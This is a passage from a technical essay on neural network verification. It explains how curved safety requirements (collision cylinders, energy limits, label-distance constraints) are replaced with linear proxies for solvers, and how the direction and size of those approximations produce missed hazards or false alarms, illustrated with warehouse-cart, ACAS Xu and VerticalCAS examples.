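# What is lost when a safety requirement is linearized so a solver can handle it

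## What a solver can check, and the steps from a requirement to a query

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, rather than test, that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range. The programs that search for such proofs, called verifiers or solvers, work on formulas. Someone must therefore first write a formula for the safety requirement, which is what people want to be true of a system in the world, such as "the aircraft do not come dangerously close". Most solvers accept only linear constraints, which are inequalities that multiply each variable by a fixed number and add up the results, such as 2x + 3y ≤ 5. Few safety requirements have that form, because distance involves squares, many rules apply only under certain conditions, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a stretch of flight rather than one instant. The translator therefore gives the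 solver a proxy constraint, a linear formula that stands in for the requirement. A successful proof establishes that the network satisfies the proxy constraint, and it supports the requirement only as far as the two agree.

### Why ReLU networks suit linear solvers

A linear program is a list of linear constraints, usually with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. The points that satisfy every constraint form a region with flat faces, called a polytope if it is bounded. The simplex method and related methods determine whether the region contains any points and, if it does, find the best one. In practice they are fast even with thousands of variables. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to take whole-number values, often only 0 or 1. These variables can represent either-or choices, but the search can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

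A ReLU network consists of linear maps and the function max(0, z), which each neuron applies to its incoming sum z. If it is known whether z is positive for every neuron, each max can be replaced by either z or 0. With this on-off pattern fixed, the whole network is a single linear function, and the search for an unsafe input within the pattern is a linear program. More generally, Wurm (2026) states in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that a formula with only additions, comparisons and fixed coefficients can describe the network and all its neuron values, and that its length grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

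The difficulty is that a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Checking whether a ReLU network's output stays within given limits is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm handles every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Wurm also notes that the linear treatment works because the inputs are unknown but the weights are fixed numbers. If the weights are unknown too, each neuron multiplies two unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. This matters to anyone who wants to repair a network by changing its weights.

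Solvers differ in how they avoid going through the patterns one by one. A mixed-integer program gives each neuron a switch *a* that is 0 or 1. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, four inequalities reproduce h = max(0, z) exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

They force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, extends the simplex method instead. It lets some neurons temporarily violate h = max(0, z), corrects them individually, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the corrections keep failing. The best-performing solvers today compute linear upper and lower bounds on the output and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's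 annual contest.

### One query in full

Take a warehouse cart that must brake whenever an obstacle stands within one metre. For simplicity the obstacle is always ahead and to the right, x₁ metres forward and x₂ metres sideways, with neither number negative. A very small network computes a braking score y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = 0.8 − h₁ − h₂

The cart brakes when y > 0. "Within one metre" means x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 with x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, which is a quarter disc. This constraint is not linear because it squares the variables. Suppose the engineer replaces the quarter disc with a square in which x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 0.7.

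The property now has the usual form: for every input x, if a condition P holds of x, then a condition Q holds of the network's output. A solver looks for an exception, an input for which P is true and Q is false. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the person writing the query has had to do the negation by hand. Here Q is y > 0, so its negation is y ≤ 0. Writing y < 0 instead would miss the violation at y = 0. The query is therefore whether there are x₁ and x₂ in the square for which the three equations above give y ≤ 0.

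The body of the query is shown below in VNN-LIB 2.0, the current standard format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the format's grammar. The network is in a separate file.

```
(declare-network cart
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.7))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

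Two neurons give four on-off patterns. If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then y = 0.8 − x₁ + x₂, and a linear program finds that its minimum over the square is 0.1, at (0.7, 0). With h₁ off and h₂ on, the minimum is also 0.1, at (0, 0.7). The other two patterns occur only where x₁ = x₂, and there y = 0.8. The score never falls to 0, so the query has no solution. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

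A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" for a false property, and complete if it always settles the question. Usage varies, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) calls a verifier sound if it reports "holds" exactly when the property is true, and complete if it always finishes. Under either definition, soundness is a property of the algorithm, and a tool that implements it can still give wrong answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though one tool with a known bug accounted for most of these answers. Many solvers also reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds. The writer of the query above explicitly permits exact reasoning with the word "real",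 and Roy and colleagues state that the result may then be unsound for the network as it runs.

### Three steps and the errors they allow

Getting from the requirement to a solver's answer takes three steps: stating the requirement as a formula, making the formula linear, and approximating the network. These steps fail in different ways.

Stating the requirement usually means moving from a whole system to one component. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of automatic emergency braking. The requirement is easy to write for the vehicle, whose distance from every object must exceed some Δ whenever it is moving. But the neural network in such a vehicle only detects objects in camera images. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on the network's inputs from the vehicle's requirement, and they describe these as guidance on where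 to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. They doubt that anyone can write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. The cart has the same problem on a smaller scale, because people want it to hit nobody, and braking at one metre achieves that only if the cart can stop within a metre and the obstacle does not move. The query above and the competition's standard tasks are open-loop checks, meaning that each covers one output for one input. A closed-loop check would cover the network together with the moving cart.

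Approximating the network is the mildest of the three steps, because it can make a proof fail but can never produce a wrong "holds". Let R be the set of outputs that the network really produces on the input region, and let R⁺ be an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains R. If every point of R⁺ is acceptable, every point of R is too. If R⁺ contains an unacceptable point, the result is inconclusive, because that point may lie outside R. For the cart, the crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ then lie between 0 and 0.7, so y could be as low as 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, and the proof fails although the property is true. A better method lets the switch *a* in the four inequalities take any value between 0 and 1. This gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.7)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 0.7)/2, so their sum is at most 0.7 and y is at least 0.1, which proves the property without splitting into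 cases. More computation can remove this kind of error.

A changed formula has no such protection. If an obstacle is exactly one metre ahead, at (1, 0), the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the cart does not brake. The proof is still valid, because (1, 0) lies outside the square, but it proves the changed formula rather than the original requirement, and a more powerful solver would return the same answer.

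The translator can guard against this when the original formula is precise. The proxy is safe if its input region contains the true region and it permits only outputs that the original permits. Any violation of the original formula then also violates the proxy, so a proof of the proxy also proves the original. For the cart, a square with sides of 1 metre contains the quarter disc, and the solver would return a fault such as (1, 0). The proxy can also produce false violations. The network y = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ brakes everywhere in the quarter disc, where x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1.42. But its score is −0.5 at the square's corner (1, 1), so the solver reports a violation there, although the point is 1.41 metres away and the original formula doesn't require braking. Flat sides that follow the curve more closely leave less room for such false violations.

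With the braking rule as the requirement, any single case falls into one of four cells:

| | Requirement met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy constraint met** | Agreement: no fault | **Missed hazard**: obstacle at (1, 0), small square, first network |
| **Proxy constraint violated** | **False alarm**: obstacle at (1, 1), large square, second network | Agreement: a real fault |

A false alarm that a solver returns as its example is called a spurious counterexample. An engineer can detect it by checking the point against the original formula. A missed hazard cannot be detected this way, because the solver returns "holds" and gives no example to check. The containment test also cannot check the step of stating the requirement, because "hits nobody" must be written as a formula before anyone can check whether a region contains it.

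### What the current format and competition allow

Cordeiro and colleagues describe version 1.0 of VNN-LIB as covering part of linear arithmetic and one network at a time. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its successor in December 2025. A query can now refer to several networks, several copies of one network, multiple inputs and outputs, and values in hidden layers. Its conditions combine comparisons with "and" and "or", and the arithmetic includes addition, subtraction and multiplication. Version 2.0 has no square roots, sines or operator for "at all times", although a writer could in principle chain a few copies of a network to represent successive moments.

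Because the format permits the product of two variables, the cart's quarter disc fits on one line:

```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))
```

A given solver may not accept that line, because Roy and colleagues made support for nonlinear arithmetic optional so that developers could adopt the format without it. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track still came in the 1.0 format as well as the new one. One benchmark in the secondary track, on adaptive cruise control, is labelled "non-linear". Five tools scored on it, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 50 instances, reporting that the property holds in 34 and fails in 16. Two other tools each reported 17 failures, so at least one instance received both verdicts. The organisers penalised none of the tools. Their rules give full credit to a counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to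 0.0001, and a case that close to the boundary may explain the disagreement.

Some translators avoid linearizing the formula by moving the difficult part into the network. Boetius and Leue build small helper networks that exactly express maxima, absolute values and combinations of "and" and "or". A competition benchmark on electrical power flow treats sines and squares similarly. It adds a component to the network that computes how badly a prediction violates the physical constraints, so the query needs only a simple limit on the output. The solver must then handle the curved functions, and a sound solver can err on them only by failing to find a proof. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the benchmark's 69 instances, while the third-place tool settled 48.

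A quadrotor benchmark in the same competition used a riskier approach, replacing the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Two tools settled all 80 instances. Their answers apply to the network, and extend to the real dynamics only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and those dynamics.

### The collision avoidance networks

Much of the evidence on linear proxies comes from aircraft collision avoidance, particularly the ACAS X family of systems developed for the US aviation regulator. Its designers computed in advance a large table with a score for each advisory (a manoeuvre the system can recommend) in each of many combinations of positions, speeds and headings. The table needs a lot of memory for an aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

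ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, has five horizontal advisories: weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. Its compressed form consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a coarse value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, one per advisory. The advisory with the lowest output is selected. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, for a total of about 600,000. These networks are the oldest benchmark in the field, and computing time is no longer an obstacle to checking them. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 standard queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query,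 finding that 139 hold and 47 fail.

The vertical system recommends climbing or descending. Its networks take as input the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time until they lose horizontal separation.

Both systems exist to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which occurs when an intruder enters a cylinder around the aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it. Whether an NMAC occurs during an encounter depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft respond, but a network's output is a set of scores for one moment. The cylinder's top and bottom are already linear constraints, −100 ≤ z ≤ 100 in feet of altitude difference, but its wall, x² + y² = 500², is curved and must be approximated by flat faces for a linear solver.

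## Replacing a curved boundary with flat ones

The wall of the collision cylinder is a circle, which a finite number of straight lines can only approximate. Whoever writes the linear version has to choose which side of the curve the lines lie on, which determines whether the errors are missed hazards or false alarms. They also have to choose how many lines to use, which determines how large the errors are.

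### Which way a tangent errs

The function g(x, y) = x² + y² − 500² is negative inside a circle of radius 500 and positive outside it. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The usual way to linearize g is to choose a point p and replace g with its tangent t, the linear function with the same value and slopes at p. The tangent of a convex function never rises above the function, so t ≤ g everywhere.

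If the requirement is to stay inside the circle, g ≤ 0, the proxy constraint t ≤ 0 holds at every safe point, but it also admits unsafe points where t is negative and g is positive. If the requirement is instead to stay out of the circle, g ≥ 0, the proxy t ≥ 0 admits only safe points, because g ≥ 0 wherever t ≥ 0. Its only error is that it forbids some safe points.

For example, suppose a drone must stay within 500 feet of its base, and an engineer linearizes g at a point 300 feet east of the base. Then t = 300² − 500² + 600(x − 300), and t ≤ 0 simplifies to x ≤ 567. This lets the drone fly 67 feet too far east and any distance north. Now suppose an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from an intruder, and g is linearized at a point 1,000 feet east of the intruder. Then t ≥ 0 simplifies to x ≥ 625. Every position the proxy permits is far enough away, but it forbids all positions west of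 that line, including safe ones on the other side of the intruder.

Part of that loss comes from the way the engineer wrote the requirement. The condition √(x² + y²) − 500 ≥ 0 describes the same safe positions, and distance is also a convex function. Linearizing this condition at the same point gives x ≥ 500, whose boundary just touches the circle. Squaring the distance added the other 125 feet, which the engineer could also avoid by linearizing the squared form at a point on the circle.

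A chord is the straight line between two points of the graph. Between those points it lies on or above a convex function, so it errs the opposite way from a tangent:

| Requirement, with g convex | Tangent in place of g | Chord in place of g, between its end points |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside: g ≤ 0 | Admits unsafe points | Forbids some safe points |
| Keep out: g ≥ 0 | Forbids some safe points | Admits unsafe points |

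For a concave function, which curves downwards, every entry flips. A function that curves both ways, such as a sine, can lie on either side of its tangent, so the translator needs to add a margin. If the second derivative of g along any line is at most M in size, the tangent's error at distance d from p is at most M·d²/2. When d is the largest distance from p in the region, t + M·d²/2 ≤ 0 is a safe replacement for g ≤ 0 throughout the region.

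A solver can sometimes check such a margin directly. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition takes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and replaces it with a set of linear models, each used in its own region with an error band around it. The queries test whether the network's output ever leaves a band. According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools settled all 60 queries, and 59 of the bands hold. The remaining band fails, so the linear model in that region can't yet safely replace the network.

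The safe choice of polygon also depends on where the curved region appears in the query. By the same containment test as for the warehouse cart, the polygon must enclose the region it replaces if that is a region of inputs, and lie inside it if that is a region of permitted outputs.

### How large the gap is

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let g be a function of one variable on a segment from a to b, with length Δ = b − a, and let its second derivative lie between −M and M. Let c be the chord through the two end points. The error e = g − c is zero at both ends, and its second derivative equals that of g, because a straight line has none. Compare e with the parabola

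q(x) = (M/2)·(x − a)·(b − x)

which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative −M. The sum e + q has second derivative g″ − M, which is never positive, so the sum is concave. A concave function that is zero at both ends cannot be negative between them, so e ≥ −q. In the same way e − q is convex and cannot be positive, so e ≤ q. The parabola is highest in the middle, where (x − a)(b − x) = Δ²/4, and this gives

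|g(x) − c(x)| ≤ M·Δ²/8

For x², M is 2 and the largest gap equals the bound, Δ²/4, at the midpoint. A tangent at the midpoint has the same error bound, but its largest error is at the ends.

Halving the length of each segment therefore cuts the error to a quarter. A range of length L needs about L·√(M/(8ε)) segments to keep the error below ε, so ten times the accuracy requires only about three times as many segments. For functions of one variable, this takes little computation.

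The formula also estimates how far a circle bulges beyond a straight side. An arc of radius r has curvature 1/r, so it rises about Δ²/(8r) above a chord of length Δ. An octagon inscribed in a circle of radius 500 feet has sides of 383 feet, which gives an estimate of 37 feet. The exact figure is 38 feet, because the arc is steeper towards the ends of the chord than the estimate assumes.

### A 500-foot disc

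A regular polygon with n sides can sit inside the circle with its corners on it (inscribed), or enclose the circle with its sides touching it (circumscribed). The sides of the inscribed polygon come as close to the centre as r·cos(π/n), and the corners of the circumscribed one reach out to r/cos(π/n). For r = 500 feet:

| Sides | Inscribed: share of the disc's area | Inscribed: deepest gap | Circumscribed: share of the disc's area | Circumscribed: distance of corners |
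|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 146 ft | 127% | 707 ft |
| 8 | 90% | 38 ft | 105% | 541 ft |
| 16 | 97% | 10 ft | 101% | 510 ft |
| 32 | 99% | 2 ft | 100.3% | 502 ft |

If the disc is the zone that an intruder must not enter, the inscribed square omits 36% of it, and any intruder in the omitted area is a missed hazard. For example, an intruder 360 feet away, opposite the middle of a side, counts as clear. The circumscribed square produces only false alarms, such as for an intruder 700 feet away in the direction of a corner. The percentages in the table are for area, not encounters. If most intruders approach from a few directions, rotating the polygon changes how often they enter the areas it misclassifies, but not the percentages.

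More sides reduce both kinds of error, but how much computation they add depends on the task. A point is inside an octagon if all eight inequalities hold, and outside if at least one fails. A verifier looking for an output inside the hazard zone adds the eight inequalities to its query. A planner that must choose a position outside the zone has to pick which side of the octagon to stay beyond, and each choice is a separate linear problem or a 0-or-1 variable in a mixed-integer program. For a path with ten checked positions, there are up to 8¹⁰ combinations, about a billion, although solvers rule out most without trying each one. Planning a robot's path around obstacles involves the same difficulty.

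### The same approximation in many dimensions

Thirty-two lines are enough for a circle, but a curved boundary is harder to approximate with flat ones when the input has hundreds of variables. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784, one for each pixel. Suppose a requirement covers every change to the image whose Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is at most 1. These changes form a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. The simplest polytope around it is a box in which each pixel may change by up to 1 in either direction, and its corners are √784 = 28 from the centre.

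The ball fills 52% of the smallest box that contains it in three dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about one part in 10⁸⁸⁹ in 784. A proof over that box would cover the ball, but it would also have to cover changes up to 28 times larger than the requirement allows, and would probably fail on one of them. The largest box inside the ball lets each pixel change by at most 1/28, or 0.036, although the requirement allows a single pixel to change by 1. If the requirement limits each pixel separately, as in the common image benchmarks, the region is already a box and no replacement is needed.

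A polytope with more faces than a box can fit more closely, but the number of faces it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose a polytope contains the unit ball and no corner lies farther than R from the centre. Each face must stay outside the ball, so it is at least 1 from the centre and cuts only a cap off the sphere of radius R. The caps must together cover that sphere, or part of the polytope would stick out beyond it. In n dimensions, one cap covers at most a fraction e^(−n/(2R²)) of the sphere, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. The polytope therefore has at least e^(n/(2R²)) faces. For n = 784 and R = 2, that is e⁹⁸, or more than 10⁴². Keeping the corners within 1% of the ball (R = 1.01) takes more than 10¹⁶⁶ faces.

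Adding variables reduces the number of inequalities needed. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in 2001 that a polytope with few faces in a higher-dimensional space can have a projection with very many faces. For a disc, their construction folds the plane repeatedly. It reflects the point (x, y) into the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, rotates it, reflects it again, and so on. Each fold halves the wedge of directions in which the point can lie, so a flat constraint on the last narrow wedge has the same effect as a constraint on every side of the polygon. Each fold adds two inequalities and doubles the number of sides, so about two dozen inequalities describe a polygon with 1,024 sides. For the 784-dimensional ball, the construction combines the coordinates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, through ten levels. The resulting polytope approximates the ball to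 within 1% using about 14,000 inequalities.

The construction has a logical limitation because it counts a point as inside if *some* values of the extra variables satisfy all the inequalities. This works for a solver searching for an input in the ball or an output in the hazard zone. To find an output outside the ball, a solver would have to show that *no* values of the extra variables work, which is a harder type of question. The standard format is also a practical obstacle. In the grammar that Roy and colleagues give for VNN-LIB 2.0, every variable belongs to a declared network, so a writer would have to declare the extra variables as inputs that the network ignores.

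Verifiers that use linear bounds can sometimes handle a curved input region without replacing its boundary with flat faces. Such a verifier computes a single linear function a·x + c that lies below the quantity of interest, and it needs only the minimum of that function over the input region. Over a box that extends ε in each direction around x₀, the minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aᵢ|. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, it is a·x₀ + c − ε·√(Σaᵢ²), which is just as easy to compute. If all 784 coefficients have the same size, the amount subtracted for the box is 28 times larger, so replacing the ball with a box loosens the bound unnecessarily.

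### Leaving the requirement curved

Alternatively, a person can write down the curved requirement and leave the approximation to the verifier. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) presented an early version of this approach, when almost all verifiers accepted only linear conditions on a network's outputs. The requirement has the form F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input, y is the output and F may be curved. The method builds a convex set that contains every combination of x, y and z = F(x, y), relaxes the network in a similar way, and computes the largest z that the relaxed problem allows. If that maximum is below zero, then so is F for every input in the region. Because the relaxed set always contains the true one, the method removes the risk of linearizing on the wrong side.

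The method was tested on three requirements that no single linear constraint on the outputs can express. One concerned a network that predicts the next state of a swinging pendulum with friction. A real pendulum with friction never gains energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration, h is the height, l is the length and ω is the angular velocity. The ω² term makes the energy nonlinear.

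Another requirement was for an image classifier for ten kinds of object. Mistaking a truck for a car is less serious than mistaking it for a cat, so Qin and colleagues took a distance d between labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and required the expected distance from the true label to be at most 0.23. The last requirement was for a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, and it limited the expected error of the sum to at most 1. Both requirements involve the probabilities that a classifier computes from its raw scores y₁, y₂, … by the softmax formula, where the probability of label j is exp(yⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials.

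For the label distance, multiplying out the positive denominator turns the requirement into

Σⱼ (dⱼ − 0.23)·exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0

The relaxation applies the rule for chords and tangents to each term. If label j is farther away than 0.23, its coefficient is positive, and the verifier bounds the exponential from above with the chord across the possible range of yⱼ. If the label is nearer, the coefficient is negative, and the verifier bounds the exponential from below with tangents. The loss depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the range. The chord lies up to 0.56 above the exponential for scores from −1 to 1, but at most 0.005 above it for scores from −0.1 to 0.1.

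For a square, the upper bound is again a chord. A product xy of two variables is neither convex nor concave, and the standard treatment is a set of four inequalities called McCormick envelopes. If x lies between l₁ and u₁ and y between l₂ and u₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound on the product:

xy ≥ l₁y + l₂x − l₁l₂

The other three pairs of limits give another lower bound and two upper bounds. These bounds are least accurate in the centre of the rectangle, where they miss the true product by a quarter of the rectangle's area. Qin and colleagues also added a constraint that links all the products. It is convex but not linear, and it needs a slower type of solver.

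Wide ranges can make a relaxation almost worthless. One of their toy examples has the condition x² − y² ≤ 4, with x between −10 and 10 and y between −9 and 9. At the point (9, 0) the left side is 81, far above the limit. But the chord for y² across the whole range is constant at 81, so the relaxation allows y² to take the value 81 even at y = 0, and the point passes. The relaxed region is a box around the true one.

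The results follow the same pattern, with losses that grow as the input range widens. For the pendulum, Qin and colleagues compared their proofs with a brute-force check on a grid of 239,000 points. At a perturbation radius of 0.02, they proved that the energy requirement holds in the neighborhoods of 70.00% of the test points, while the grid search found no violation in the neighborhoods of 73.98%, a gap of 3.98 percentage points. At a radius of 0.06, the gap was 22.05 points. If the range of predicted velocities triples along with the radius, the chord error in the squared velocity grows ninefold, which probably explains much of the increase. They call the grid search exhaustive, but it can miss violations between its points, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

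Exhaustive search is not feasible for images, so Qin and colleagues compare the method with an attack that follows gradients to search for violations. The gap is the share of test images for which the method found no proof and the attack found no violation. For the label distance, the gap stayed below 0.9 percentage points for changes of up to 6/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For the sum of two digits, it was under 1.5 points at 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. An appendix gives larger figures for two digits, 4.2 and 19.9 points, and 14.1 and 49.7 points for three digits. Qin and colleagues suspect that the larger gaps come from the products of probabilities, whose number grows with each added digit. Each gap may also include violations that the attack missed.

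The pendulum experiment also suggests what a project loses by dropping a nonlinear requirement altogether. A second network, trained only to predict the next state, would have been preferred on ordinary test accuracy, because its one-step error was 0.054, against 0.072 for the network trained with an energy penalty. But the method could prove the energy requirement for far fewer of the second network's test points. When both networks simulated 200 steps in a row, the pendulum of the network trained with the penalty came to rest, as the real one does, while the second network's kept swinging.

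### What current verifiers do with curves

There is a limit to how tight a relaxation computed once for the whole input region can be. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured this limit for the network's part of the problem in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They computed the best possible convex relaxation of each layer taken separately, which took more than 22 years of processor time, and used it to find how large a change to an image each network provably tolerates. The smallest changes that an attack needed were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven figure. Because each layer's relaxation was already the best possible, better lines around each individual curve would not have closed that gap.

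Branch-and-bound, which the best solvers already use on ReLU networks, gets past this limit. The verifier splits the range of an intermediate value in two and bounds each half separately. For a ReLU neuron, the natural place to split is 0, since the neuron is exactly linear on either side. A curve has no such point, but splitting still helps because, by the chord formula, each half has a quarter of the error bound. For example, the chord under a sine between 0 and π lies up to 1 below the curve. After a split in the middle, the largest gap is 0.21.

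*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this to sines, products, squares, quotients and other functions. Its method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. To choose where to split a range, GenBaB uses a table computed in advance. For each type of function and each possible range, the table lists the point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines. To choose which range to split, GenBaB uses bounds saved from the initial attempt to estimate quickly how much each split would improve the final result.

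Choosing the right range matters most. On 100 difficult image queries for a small network with sine activations, the verifier proved 4 without splitting and 9 with a simple splitting rule. Choosing ranges better raised this to 56, and the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

The power-flow benchmark is a more relevant test for safety requirements because its curves are in the requirement rather than in the network that makes the prediction. Shi and colleagues proved 16 of the 23 queries in the 2023 version without splitting. Splitting only the ReLU neurons raised this to 18 or 21, depending on how the verifier chose them, and splitting the sines, products and squares as well raised it to 22. The remaining query had a real counterexample. Approximating the curves inside the verifier only added computing time, whereas the same approximation made by the translator would have lost an unknown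 amount of safety.

In the 2026 competition, other tools settled far fewer of this benchmark's 69 queries than α,β-CROWN, which settled nearly all of them. PyRAT settled 40, NNV 19 and SuperSimple 17. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN but never splits. On the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, NNV settled 19 of 50 queries. Ladner and colleagues do not describe that benchmark's requirement, so the result shows that several tools accept nonlinear conditions but is little evidence of how strongly curved a condition they can handle.

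A query in VNN-LIB 2.0 can express only some curved requirements directly. The format's arithmetic covers polynomials, including the pendulum's energy, but it has no exponential function. The other two requirements of 2019 would therefore need the softmax formula to be a layer of the network. The network would then output probabilities, which would make the label distance a linear constraint and the two-digit sum a polynomial in the outputs of two copies of the network. Published accounts disagree on how much of this the older format could express. Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 already had the same arithmetic operations, while the competition report lists linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools accepted different variants of it.

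Splitting also has a limit on curved boundaries that it doesn't have on ReLU networks. A ReLU network needs only one split per neuron, so a verifier can in principle always finish. On a curve, each split shrinks the gap but never removes it. If the requirement holds with some margin, enough splits will prove it, though possibly not in the time available. If the worst case lies exactly on the boundary, the verifier may keep splitting forever. Mosaic, a tool that adds polynomial conditions to verifiers built for linear ones, instead combines approximation with exact reasoning. Its applications include vertical collision avoidance, where the boundary consists of aircraft trajectories.

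## Vertical collision avoidance: a safe region redrawn with straight lines

An aircraft that starts to climb follows a parabola until it reaches its new climb rate, then a straight line. The region in which another aircraft is safe from it has an edge of the same shape. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) replaced that edge with straight segments so that Reluplex could search a set of networks for unsafe advisories. They then varied the length of the segments and the side of the curve they lay on to see what difference this made.

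Their networks belong to VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for commercial aircraft. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the input τ is the time until the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. The nine advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", two that call for a climb or a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and four that strengthen a climb or descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons, and the system issues the advisory with the highest output.

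### From a flight path to a safe region

Suppose the ownship is climbing at rate v and receives an advisory to climb at rate w or faster. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a = g/4 or more, about 8 ft/s², or at g/3 for the strengthened advisories. After t seconds the ownship has gained at least

½·a·t² + v·t  until it reaches the rate w
w·t − (w − v)²/(2a)  from then on

If the ownship is flying level when it receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), its path curves for about three seconds. Ten seconds after the advisory, the ownship is at least 211 feet higher. A level-flying intruder that arrives at that moment is safe if it is less than 111 feet above the ownship's original altitude, because it will pass more than 100 feet below the ownship. No position above the path counts as safe, because the pilot is free to climb faster.

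These regions come from Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about physical systems under computer control, to show that no NMAC occurs if every advisory is safe in this sense. The theorem assumes that the aircraft's relative horizontal velocity and the intruder's climb rate are constant, and that the pilot complies immediately.

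Their original formula quantifies over every future time t, which is convenient in a proof but makes the formula too slow to evaluate billions of times. They therefore wrote a second version as a list of cases without the quantifier and proved the two equivalent, so the translation loses nothing. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to this pair of formulas as an example of how a safety proof can carry over when someone rewrites the model.

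The loss was in the definition of safety, which counted an advisory as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever. When Jeannin and colleagues presented their first results to the designers of ACAS X, the designers found this definition too restrictive and considered many of the reported violations false alarms. ACAS X deliberately begins with mild advice and strengthens it only if the encounter becomes more threatening, so that it disturbs pilots as little as possible. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that nuisance alerts distract pilots and reduce their trust, and that the current system, TCAS, is prone to issuing many of them in busy airspace.

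Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. To construct the safeable region, they assume the pilot follows the advisory for ε seconds and find the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach. They then draw two paths, one with the strongest available climb from the lowest position and one with the strongest available descent from the highest. An intruder below the climbing path or above the descending path can still be avoided.

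They tested a development version of the ACAS X table against both definitions, counting a state as a violation only if some other advisory would have passed. The "safe" definition gave about 15 billion violations among 196 billion states, all with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. The "safeable" definition gave between 32 million and 899 million among 648 billion states, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot was assumed to react. That is at most about 6% as many violations, across more than three times as many states.

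Some of the remaining violations look serious. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, both are descending, and the gap closes at only 90 ft/s. The table recommends maintaining the descent. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 ft/min and the strongest advisory is 2,500 ft/min, so no later descent advisory would get it clear in time. An immediate climb would have worked. Other violations may be harmless, because the safeable condition assumes that the follow-up advisory is fixed at the start, whereas the real system can select it later based on how the encounter develops.

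### Fitting the region to the network's inputs

Julian and colleagues used the safeable region with ε set to one second. Several features of it did not fit a linear query.

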